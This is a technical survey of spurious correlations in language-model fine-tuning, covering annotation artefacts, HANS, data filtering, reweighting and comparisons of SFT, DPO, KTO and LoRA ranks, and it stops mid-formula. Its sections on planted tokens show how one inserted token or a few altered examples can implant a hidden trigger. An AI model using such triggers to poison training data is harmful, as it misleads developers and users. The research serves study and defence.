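# Spurious correlations in the supervised fine-tuning of language models

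## What a spurious correlation in fine-tuning data is

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of a pretrained language model on example prompts, each paired with the response the model should give. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions, writes code on request or sorts reviews into good and bad. The examples always contain patterns that their makers didn't intend to teach. If the prompts that call for code also happen to be formally worded, the wording predicts the code, and a model can learn to write code because a prompt is formal. A spurious correlation is a link like this one, which holds in the training data but not in the task itself. The rule a model learns by relying on it is called a shortcut. A shortcut does no harm while the correlation holds, but it fails where the correlation breaks, often on inputs that a person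 would find ordinary.

### What the training rewards

By default, a pretrained model only continues text. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook the RLHF Book, gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model might continue the pattern by asking for the capital of Germany, whereas after SFT it answers that the capital is Paris.

Training proceeds token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position of the target response the model has the prompt and the target's earlier tokens as input, and it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is for one example

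L(θ) = − Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the target response, and π_θ is the probability under a model with weights θ. Training averages this sum over the dataset. A target token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if the model gave it 0.99.

Developers usually leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so that the model isn't trained to predict what users type. But as Sebastian Raschka points out, the model still learns how the prompt affects the answer, because x remains in the formula as the condition. The model can therefore use the prompt's topic, politeness and stray formatting to predict the answer.

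Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* that the standard loss sets a target probability of 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for every other token, even where several continuations would do. They also show that the correction for each token depends only on the probability the model assigned minus the target probability. If the model gave code a probability of 0.7, the correction is the same whether that probability came from the request or from the tone around it. The correction then travels back through the network to whatever internal features were active, including any feature that always accompanies the real reason. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, start from the resulting problem that the updates cannot separate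 what made the task learnable from what merely went with it, so the model learns both.

Many fine-tuning experiments use LoRA, which reduces compute by freezing the pretrained weights and training a low-rank matrix to add to each weight matrix. The rank of the added matrix limits how much fine-tuning can change the weights.

### A worked example

A fine-tuning dataset might contain 1,000 prompts. Half ask for code in formal language, and their target responses are code. The other half are casual chat, and their target responses are plain prose. The rules "a request for code means code" and "formal wording means code" both fit all 1,000 examples. If a single token decided between code and prose, and a model gave a probability of 0.99 to whatever its rule predicted, the loss would be about 0.01 per example under either rule, so it would not favour one over the other. Which of the two confounded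 features the model learns then depends on something other than fit, such as regularisation. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) attributes the choice in its experiments to regularisation.

Adding 50 casually worded requests for code, under 5% of the resulting 1,050 examples, is enough to tell the two rules apart. The request rule still gets every example right, but the wording rule gets the 50 new ones wrong, and because its predictions are confident, each error has a loss of 4.6. The wording rule's average loss rises to about 0.23, more than twenty times that of the request rule.

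They still leave open the possibility that a model could learn to write code whenever a prompt is formal *or* asks for code. That rule fits all 1,050 examples, but a model following it would respond to a formal letter of condolence with code. The data needs formal prompts that call for prose to provide evidence against this rule.

| Rule the model might learn | Errors in the original 1,000 | After adding 50 casual code requests | After also adding 50 formal chats |
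|---|---|---|---|
| Code if the prompt asks for code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code if the wording is formal | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Code if either is true | 0 | 0 | 50 |

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses the standard vocabulary of research on classifiers, defining a group as one combination of an incidental attribute and a label. It notes that when the correlation is perfect, some groups are missing from the training set. The example has four groups (formal or casual, code or prose), and the original data contains only two of them.

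The arithmetic makes the data look slightly better than it is, since a real model need not follow a single rule completely. It can give some weight to both features, or it can keep the wording rule and memorise the 50 exceptions. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, associate this kind of memorisation with models that have parameters to spare. Counterexamples therefore discourage the shortcut but do not rule it out.

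The formal-wording case comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI released its full training data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that the model tends to produce unrequested code when a prompt uses elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

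### When a correlation counts as spurious

The natural definition of a spurious correlation compares how often a response follows a feature in the training data, P_data(response | feature), with how often it does so in the task, P_task(response | feature). In the original 1,000 examples, every formal prompt gets code, so the first frequency is 1. If only one in five of the formal prompts that users will send asks for code, the second is 0.2, and the gap of 0.8 is the spurious part of the correlation.

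This works well when the fault lies in how somebody collected the data. Steinmann and colleagues call such correlations sampling-induced. In their example, a photographer's signature appears on every waterbird picture in a dataset and on no landbird picture. But some correlations also hold in the world. Waterbirds spend more time in front of water, so a perfectly representative set of photographs would still link the background to the label. Steinmann and colleagues call this correlation world-induced and count it as spurious too, because the aim was to classify the bird, not its surroundings. They define a correlation as spurious if it connects the target with any feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way, however strong the correlation is.

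So "the task" has to be defined by what makes a response right, which a sample of likely inputs cannot show. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues for an extreme version of this view. In tasks meant to test language understanding, it argues, no single word should carry any information about the label, so with two labels P_task should be one half for every word. Film reviews containing "amazing" do tend to be positive, which is useful for sorting reviews, but anyone who wants a machine that understands how people express sentiment should treat that correlation as a distraction.

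Other authors have tried to avoid this dependence on purpose by defining a spurious correlation as one that holds in training but not in testing. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) shows that a strict version of this definition would count no correlation as genuine, because none holds under every possible distribution. A workable definition therefore seems to need some reference to an intended use.

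For single tokens there is a version that a program can compute. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, use conditional entropy, H(y | t), the uncertainty that remains about the label y once one knows that the text contains the token t. They call a set S of tokens spurious for a label when

H(y | tᵢ) ≪ H(y | tⱼ) for every tᵢ in S and every tⱼ outside S

With two equally common labels, an uninformative token leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. A token that appears with one label nine times in ten leaves about 0.47 bits, and one that always appears with the same label leaves none. In ordinary classification data, most tokens have values near the maximum, so the exceptions are easy to spot. However, the measure doesn't distinguish relevant tokens from spurious ones. The word "Python" in a prompt would also have a low conditional entropy with respect to code,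 because the two are related. Mateos Salles and colleagues acknowledge that some of these associations are meaningful and restrict their own study to tokens that have no bearing on the label. Someone who knows the task still has to decide which of the tokens found by their formula are spurious.

### Where the correlations come from

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat dataset curation as a confounder, a common cause of both the task and the incidental property that accompanies it. This happens in several ways. Annotators develop different phrasing habits for different labels. Templates give all the questions on one subject the same sentence pattern, and *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that current models rely on such links between syntax and subject. Narrow sampling leaves out part of the range, as when every arithmetic problem in a training set has an answer between 1 and 5. Combining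 datasets built for different purposes makes the quirks of each predictive of the behaviour it teaches. When a teacher model writes the responses, they carry its style as well as the content.

Spurious correlations can arise without anyone intending them, and they can be oddly specific. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, automatically searched the Tülu 3 data for prompt features that correlate with response features. They found that the phrase "I hope it is correct" correlated with multi-part problems and with problems that featured a character. The trained model had learned the phrase, and used it more often for a coding prompt with several parts and a character than for one with neither. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a different fine-tune from the same model family, never used it.

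### Tests that break the correlation

Developers usually test a trained model by measuring its accuracy on examples they set aside before training. If the test set in the worked example had also come from the 1,000 prompts, a model that followed wording alone would score 100%. More generally, Gardner and colleagues point out that artefacts of a biased collection procedure persist in any test set drawn by the same procedure, where a model can exploit them for high scores. Including a few counterexamples in the test set does not help much if the developer looks only at average accuracy. On the 1,050 prompts, the wording rule scores 95% overall but 0% on casual requests for code. For this reason, researchers who study classifiers often report accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

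An out-of-distribution test, one whose inputs differ from the training data, can deliberately separate the feature from the response. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) ran such a test on Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a short name and a one-sentence description, and the model is supposed to choose by the description. They fine-tuned one version on ordinary examples and another on ordinary examples plus copies with the names replaced or moved onto the wrong descriptions. The two versions scored similarly on 951 ordinary questions, at 86.4% and 87.5%. When they moved every name in the test questions onto another option's description, the first version chose the option with the right name and the wrong description 58.8% of the time, and the second did so 10.9% of the time.

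Mateos Salles and colleagues ran a similar check with a shortcut they had planted. They fine-tuned a model on data in which a single date token appeared only in texts of one class, then inserted such a token into every test text. The fine-tuned model assigned 24,686 of the 25,000 texts to that class, compared with 14,003 for the base model.

With free-text answers there may be no label to swap, but researchers can change a question's style without changing its substance. Murray and colleagues rewrote logic questions in the format of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples. The model's accuracy fell, while that of Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, hardly changed. This comparison suggests that the new format did not simply make the questions harder.

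All these tests are limited to features that someone already suspects, and passing one shows only that the model doesn't rely on the feature it varies.

### Diversity and quality

To remedy spurious correlations, practitioners usually ask for more diverse, higher-quality data, but "diverse" and "quality" are both ambiguous in a way that matters for this problem.

A dataset can be diverse in its topics or in its combinations of feature and response. Extending the 500 formal coding requests to 50 programming languages and a hundred kinds of program would make the topics far more varied, but the set would still contain no casual requests for code. Collecting more data in the same way does not help either. Gardner and colleagues model a biased annotator who, with probability r, discards an example in which a word appears with the "wrong" one of two labels. The other label then accompanies the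 word with a frequency of 1/(2 − r). At r = 0.5 that is two thirds, and a larger sample only brings the observed figure closer to two thirds.

Khan and colleagues tested something close to this distinction. When they enriched the training data only with neutral names (letters, numbers and random strings), the model still followed the misleading name on 51.6% of the altered questions. When they instead moved real names onto other options' descriptions, it did so on 6.8%. Neutral names add variety, but training penalizes a model for relying on meaningful names only when an example's name and description point to different answers.

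Quality is also ambiguous. It can mean that the responses are correct, or that a person or a model has rated them highly, and neither rules out a spurious correlation. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, built a question-answering set in which up to 90% of the correct answers contain an irrelevant date. A model could learn from these correct answers the false rule that good answers mention a date. Removing label noise (examples whose given answer is wrong) would not change such a set. In the worked example, all 1,000 responses are correct, and they could all be excellent without removing the correlation. Selecting by rating might even do harm. If the rater marked down casually worded prompts as careless, the filter would remove the 50 requests that distinguish the two rules.

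## Text classification and the first attempts to clean the data

Much of the early research on spurious correlations in language models used text classifiers, and its main test case was natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model receives a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis, and must label the pair as entailment (the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise), contradiction (definitely false) or neutral (possibly true). Training a pretrained model on such labeled pairs is supervised fine-tuning with a single label as the response, so errors are easy to count. Researchers tried nearly every kind of data cleaning on this task.

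### How crowd workers left clues

The Stanford dataset SNLI has about 550,000 training pairs. Crowd workers read an image caption, which served as the premise, and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise the task should be impossible, since the same hypothesis can be true of one picture and false of another. Always guessing the most common label gives 34.3% accuracy on SNLI, but the classifier reached 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with premises from many genres, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against about 35% for guessing. Poliak and colleagues found in the same year that models given only the hypothesis beat guessing on six of ten inference datasets, as *Mitigating Annotation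 Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports.

The clues, which researchers call annotation artefacts, came from shortcuts the workers took. An easy way to contradict a caption is to negate it, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. "Sleeping" did too, because it is incompatible with almost any activity. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a purpose or a cause. For entailment, they removed detail, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some", which also made these hypotheses shorter. The instructions probably encouraged some of this. Their example of an entailed hypothesis for the two dogs was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the finished dataset.

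None of these labels were wrong. As Gururangan and colleagues stress, the fault lies in the distribution of examples.

They also split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hard score is still far above chance, so the model had learned more than the clues, but less than its overall score of 86.5% suggested.

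### The HANS test

The hard pairs still came from the same workers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, instead wrote new pairs from templates to test for specific shortcuts. Their test set, HANS, targets three related rules:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This rule wrongly accepts "The doctor paid the actor" as following from "The doctor was paid by the actor".
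- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

Training on MultiNLI encourages a model to learn these rules. The training set contains 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting pairs, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model can classify them correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the overlap rule.

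McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a leading pretrained model at the time, on MultiNLI. It scored 84% on the ordinary test set. On HANS, it got at least 95% of the entailment pairs right for each rule. On the pairs where the rules gave the wrong answer, its accuracy was 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent, while guessing would have given 50%. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, but they were about equally accurate on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so the rules probably don't explain their mistakes.

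BERT probably had the necessary grammar. Earlier research had found it good at tasks that require telling subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on HANS pairs that swapped the two. McCoy and colleagues therefore suspected that the training data was the problem, and added 30,000 HANS-like examples, equal to about 8% of the original training set. BERT's accuracy then rose to 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

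To test whether BERT had merely memorised the templates, they repeated the experiment while withholding some of the 30 sentence types from the added training examples. Accuracy on withheld non-entailment pairs with relative clauses rose from 18% to 84%, but accuracy on withheld pairs in which a passive sentence entails its active version fell from 100% to 0%. The added examples still included many passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses, and BERT may have replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means no entailment.

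Later work suggests that HANS somewhat exaggerates the original problem. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) compared the non-entailment pairs in HANS with high-overlap, non-entailment pairs from MultiNLI. RoBERTa-large, a stronger successor to BERT, scored 56.2% on the HANS pairs and 93.6% on the MultiNLI pairs. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so a model can fail because they are unfamiliar as well as because it relies on the shortcut.

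### Editing examples to reverse the label

People can write the counterexamples that a dataset lacks. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. In ordinary reviews, the word "horror" predicts a negative label. A worker who makes a negative horror review positive has no reason to remove the word, so it appears once with each label and no longer predicts either.

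A BERT model fine-tuned on 3,400 film reviews, half originals and half edits, was more accurate on out-of-distribution text than one fine-tuned on 3,400 unedited reviews. Accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews, though nobody had edited these test texts. On the original kind of film review, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 88.5%.

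For natural language inference, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis. BERT trained on 8,300 pairs that included edits scored 64.6% on test pairs with edited premises, compared with 44.6% when trained on the same number of unedited pairs. Training on 500,000 unedited pairs, about sixty times as many, raised the score only to 54.3%. However, the test pairs came from the same editing process as the training pairs, so this is weaker evidence than the Amazon or Yelp results.

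The approach depends on which features the workers happen to change. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers, whose edits overlapped by only about 25% on average, and kept one version at random. Each pair therefore shows the model one of several ways to reverse a review's sentiment. After other researchers had obtained mixed results with edited data, Nitish Joshi and He He examined the consequences in a 2022 paper. They found that the edited features were reliable, but that training on them could keep a model from learning equally valid features that nobody had edited, and could even strengthen existing spurious correlations. They concluded that the edits were not diverse enough.

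### Filtering out the easy examples

Editing is slow, and it requires people to notice what matters. AFLite, an algorithm that first appeared with the commonsense benchmark *WinoGrande* (2019), instead looks for examples that are suspiciously easy to classify. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random 10% of the data, set that part aside, and use the model to convert every remaining example into a vector.
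2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. For each split, train a linear classifier on the vectors in one part and predict the labels in the other.
3. Score each example by how often these predictions were correct.
4. Delete the highest-scoring examples and repeat from step 2, until too few examples exceed a chosen score or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

The procedure does not require a list of suspected features. It kept 182,000 of the 550,000 pairs. Le Bras and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large separately on these pairs, on the full set, and on a random sample of 182,000 pairs. The table shows accuracy on the HANS pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

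| HANS rule | All 550,000 pairs | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| Subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| Constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

Models trained on the third of the data chosen this way scored higher on HANS than models trained on all of it. The result for HANS's constituent category is noisy, with a standard deviation of 15 points across five runs, and the gains were mostly specific to HANS. On stress tests, models trained on the filtered and full data scored within two points of each other, and on questions about who did what to whom, those trained on the filtered data did worse (69.9% against 72.6%).

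The filter doesn't separate examples that are easy for different reasons. Because the vectors come from a capable model, RoBERTa, a linear classifier may succeed on an example because it contains a clue or because the vectors capture its meaning. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered more strictly, down to 92,000 pairs, RoBERTa's accuracy was 62.6% on the filtered test data, compared with 92.6% on the original. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and the researchers acknowledge that the filter may be removing genuinely easy examples.

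Gururangan and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty and another. Deleting easy pairs removes real facts, such as that a dog is an animal. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses and becomes a new clue to the label. They suggested balancing artefacts across the labels instead of eliminating them.

### Balancing every word against the label

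Gardner and colleagues, who hold that no single word should predict the label, turned this into a statistical test. For a word that occurs n times, and appears with some label in a proportion p̂ of those occurrences, they compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the proportion expected without bias, one third for SNLI's three labels. A large z means that chance is an unlikely explanation. After their correction for testing 28,000 words, a word that occurs 100 times would have to appear with one label about 57% of the time to count as an artefact. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, about 36% is enough.

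The test therefore finds many more artefacts than the well-known ones. "For" and "to" have the highest scores for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment. These slight imbalances still affect models. When Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI, the average probability of entailment was 14.7 points higher for words strongly associated with that label than for weakly associated words. The formula also implies that larger datasets are harder to balance, since any fixed bias in how people write becomes detectable once the dataset is large enough.

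Gardner and colleagues diagnose the problem and propose balanced data as a target, but they don't report an out-of-distribution gain from training on it. Roy Schwartz and Gabriel Stanovsky argued in 2022 that this is the wrong target. Stronger models exploit ever smaller correlations, so balancing single words isn't enough. For instance, a dataset could balance "not" and "bad" separately and still contain "not bad" only in positive reviews. They also warned that a dataset with no such correlations would lose useful information about the world. Joshi and colleagues report another of Schwartz and Stanovsky's objections, that balancing one feature may unbalance others.

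Joshi and colleagues themselves object that balancing treats two different kinds of feature alike. They separate them with two probabilities from the study of causation:

- The **probability of necessity** is the chance that an example's label would change if one changed the feature.
- The **probability of sufficiency** is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

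A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. The word "not", however, can be necessary for determining the label. The hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise in which the differential compounds over time, and nobody can determine the label if "not" is blanked out. The word isn't sufficient, because many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. Still, a model that ignored "not" would be wrong more often, regardless of how the word correlates with the label.

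They tested how balancing affects an irrelevant feature, "!!" added to the end of some MultiNLI hypotheses, and a necessary one, word overlap. For each feature, they split the examples into two groups, made the labels equally common within each group, trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. With "!!", the choice of training group made little difference. With overlap, a model trained on balanced high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data. Entailments with few shared words often depend on knowledge of the world, such as the fact that northern Canada is cold, which the model had not learned from the high-overlap pairs. Erasing the information about overlap from the model's internal representations also sharply reduced its accuracy, while erasing the information about "!!"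 did not.

I think this is the more useful account for anyone preparing fine-tuning data. Breaking the correlation is enough when a feature is irrelevant, but when the feature is necessary, the data must also show its effect in many different contexts.

### Rare examples, before and after training

All these remedies depend on the correlation being common enough to notice. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers after adding a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class. They then measured how often adding the pattern to a test image noticeably raised the predicted probability of that class. With some patterns, altering one to three of 50,000 or more training images was enough to clearly increase that rate. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed.

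They then tried to remove the correlation from the trained network. One method continued training without the altered images, for as many passes through the data as the original training. The other mathematically approximated how the network would have turned out without them. Neither noticeably weakened the correlation. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, and random noise added to the images during training reduced it but did not remove it entirely. A network trained from scratch without the altered images would never have encountered the pattern, so deletion may still be useful, but these results suggest that it matters a great deal whether one deletes the examples before or after training.

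Varun Mulchandani and Jung-Eun Kim reported a more encouraging result at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They found that models learn a spurious feature mostly from a small share of the examples that contain it, mainly those whose genuine features are hard to learn. Pruning a small part of the dataset that contains these examples before training largely removed the correlation. Their method can be used without knowing what the feature is or which examples contain it.

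The strength of the spurious signal can explain why AFLite deletes the easiest examples and this method deletes hard ones. In SNLI, the clues are strong enough to make an example easy. Mulchandani and Kim concentrated on weak spurious signals, which don't make an example easy by themselves. A model can classify most of their examples by the genuine feature, and the spurious one helps only where the genuine one is hard to detect. Whether to prune easy or hard examples may therefore depend on the strength of the correlation, which developers often don't know.

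### Changing the training instead

Other researchers kept the data and changed how much each part of it counts. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced a version of group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, for neural networks in 2019. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of the average loss L_g(θ)

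For MultiNLI, they defined the groups by the label and whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. Accuracy on the worst group improved by 10 to 40 percentage points across this task and two image tasks, but only with stronger regularisation than usual or with early stopping. Without these, a large network can fit every training example, which leaves no training loss in any group for the method to reduce.

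Polina Kirichenko and colleagues showed in 2022 that retraining only a network's last layer can be enough. They first trained the whole network in the ordinary way, then retrained the last layer on a small set of examples with balanced groups. This matched or beat more elaborate methods on standard benchmarks. For this to work, the earlier layers must already have represented the genuine feature, and the last layer must have given it too little weight. The same explanation fits BERT, which failed on HANS even though it encodes grammatical information.

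Both methods need someone to identify the groups, at least in a small sample. Yang and colleagues point out that this can be hard when the correlation is rare. Reweighting also can't help when a group is missing, as in the 1,000 prompts that contained no casual request for code.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, address this case by stating the intended rule in words. Their cleanest test is a set of 200 arithmetic examples in which the two inputs are always y − 2 and y + 2 and the answer is y. "Add 2 to the first input" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit every example, and no relabelling or selection of this data could separate them. For each example their method computes three losses on the same correct answer: L₀ for the plain prompt, L₊ for the prompt preceded by a statement of the intended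 rule, and L₋ for the prompt preceded by a misleading rule. It then minimises

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

where λ and γ set the strength of the added terms. Because L₋ has a minus sign, the training discourages the model from reaching the correct answer under the misleading rule.

The two rules give different answers on the test questions, which mention neither rule. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave the first-input answer 65.3% of the time and the second-input answer 34.7%. With the new loss, it followed the stated rule 96.3% of the time when that rule favoured the first input and 100% when it favoured the second. Adding the intended rule to the training prompts without the new loss gave 54.2% and 51.6%. The minus sign also matters, since ordinary fine-tuning on all three versions of each prompt gave 60.0% and 84.2%.

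The gains were smaller on a more realistic task, diagnosis from synthetic patient histories. Some of the training prompts included an early suggestion of a diagnosis, which was right 70% of the time. When every suggestion in the test was misleading, Gao and colleagues' method raised accuracy from 37.0% to 45.2%, but stating the rule in the training prompts achieved 43.7%. Their model scored 68.2% without suggestions, so misleading ones still lowered its accuracy by 23 points. The method also requires someone to describe both the right rule and the wrong one the model might learn before training. This is easier for a suspected shortcut like this one than for the oddly specific associations that automated searches find in chat-model data.

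## Planted shortcuts and the training methods compared on them

A researcher who plants a correlation in the training data knows which shortcut to look for, and can vary the correlation's strength while keeping the rest of the data the same. Planted correlations are therefore a natural way to compare training methods, although researchers have so far often varied other things along with the method.

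### Imitating good answers or comparing them with bad ones

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only good answers, while preference methods also use bad ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes two responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and trains the model to favour the chosen one more strongly than it did before training. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't need pairs and instead trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the DPO loss is

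−log σ( β [ log(π_θ(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where π₀ is the model before training, σ is the logistic function and β scales the difference. If every chosen response contains a date and no rejected one does, the model can reduce this loss by making dates more likely, without learning which answers are correct. SFT also makes dates more likely, but it has to raise the probability of all the other tokens in the correct answer as well.

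Shuieh and colleagues compared the three methods on two kinds of planted artefact. In the first, which they call feature ambiguity, correct answers contain an irrelevant feature, such as a date or a common word like "the", that incorrect answers lack. In the second, distributional narrowness, the training examples cover only part of the task's range. For example, they kept arithmetic answers between 1 and 5 by adding a step to existing word problems, so a question about baseball cards whose answer was 20 ended with an instruction to divide by 20.

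They planted nine such patterns across three tasks: answering questions about a document, solving arithmetic problems, and writing text under constraints such as a maximum sentence length. Each pattern affected 10% of the training examples in some runs and 90% in others. They trained three sizes of Llama model (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) with three training methods, which produced 162 checkpoints, and tested these on a wider range of inputs than the training data covered. The table shows accuracy averaged over the model sizes, first at 10% and then at 90% contamination.

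| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Arithmetic: a common word in correct answers | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Documents: a particular word in correct answers | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Documents: a date in correct answers | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
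| Documents: answer in the last 70% of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Documents: correct response is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

SFT scored well below the preference methods on arithmetic. It usually scored higher on document questions, at about 40–48% compared with 30–34%. Two of the three constrained-writing patterns were uninformative because nearly all the models scored close to zero.

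More contamination often made little difference, and SFT's accuracy on the narrow arithmetic set rose by ten points. The large drops came from the last two document sets. Learning to respond "no answer" can do more harm than learning to insert an irrelevant date, because it replaces the whole answer, while the date can leave the rest intact.

Shuieh and colleagues suspect that SFT did better on documents because matching the whole correct response teaches a model to attend to the passage, and that preference methods did better on arithmetic because they contrast right and wrong reasoning steps. But the training settings also differed. SFT made three passes through the data while the preference methods made one, and its learning rate was four to seven times as high as theirs. DPO's accuracy on documents stayed between 30.1% and 31.1% in seven of the eight conditions, as one would expect if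 training had barely changed the models' answers. Without scores for the models before training, or for training on uncontaminated data, we can't tell whether DPO resisted the shortcuts or learned little in general.

The planted features may also have been more relevant than intended. The example Shuieh and colleagues give from the date set is a question about when a motorcycle racer made his championship debut, so a correct answer needs a date. If many of the questions were like this one, a model that learned to supply dates would sometimes have been right to do so.

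### One token and the rank of LoRA

In the date-token experiment by Mateos Salles and colleagues, one planted token moved nearly all film reviews to the class it had accompanied in training. When the researchers paired the token with the other class instead, the model assigned 24,488 of the 25,000 reviews to that class. In both cases, the token appeared in every training text of its class, and the fine-tuning used LoRA with a rank of 64.

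LoRA adds a product BA to each weight matrix, where B has r columns and A has r rows, so the rank r limits how many independent directions the update can use. Mateos Salles and colleagues compared ranks of 1, 16, 32 and 64 on models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. They planted tokens in half of one class's texts, either one per text (light contamination) or enough to equal 10% of the text's length (heavy contamination). They then measured how much more accurate each model was on test texts with the tokens in their usual class than on clean texts. A large gap suggests that the model relies on the tokens.

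Raising the rank had opposite effects in the two settings. With one country name per film review, the gap for a 335-million-parameter model grew from 0.7 percentage points at rank 1 to 3.0 at rank 64. With heavy contamination by dates, it shrank from 11.5 points to 4.0, and for the smallest model from 20.1 to 7.0. Mateos Salles and colleagues explain that a low rank limits memorisation when the spurious signal is weak, but that when the signal is strong, a higher rank lets the model learn genuine features as well.

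The pattern has exceptions. With a single date instead of a country name, the gap for the 335-million-parameter model fell slightly as rank increased, even under light contamination. Under heavy contamination, the smallest model's gap on a financial dataset rose from zero at rank 1 to 5.9 at rank 64. The effect of rank also depends on training length. After 500 steps on film reviews, the smallest model's gaps at ranks 1 and 64 differed by 13 points, but after 30,000 steps they differed by one point (5.3 against 4.3). Much of the apparent weakness of low ranks may therefore come from stopping training early, when the model has learned the easy token but not much about sentiment.

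A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean less reliance on the token. Because the tokens appear only in the class they signal, they can raise accuracy only where the model would otherwise have made a mistake. Suppose there are K classes, half of one class's test texts contain tokens, and the model gets a fraction a of that class right without them. If the tokens corrected every error in the texts that contain them, the gap in accuracy averaged over classes would be

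(1 − a) / 2K

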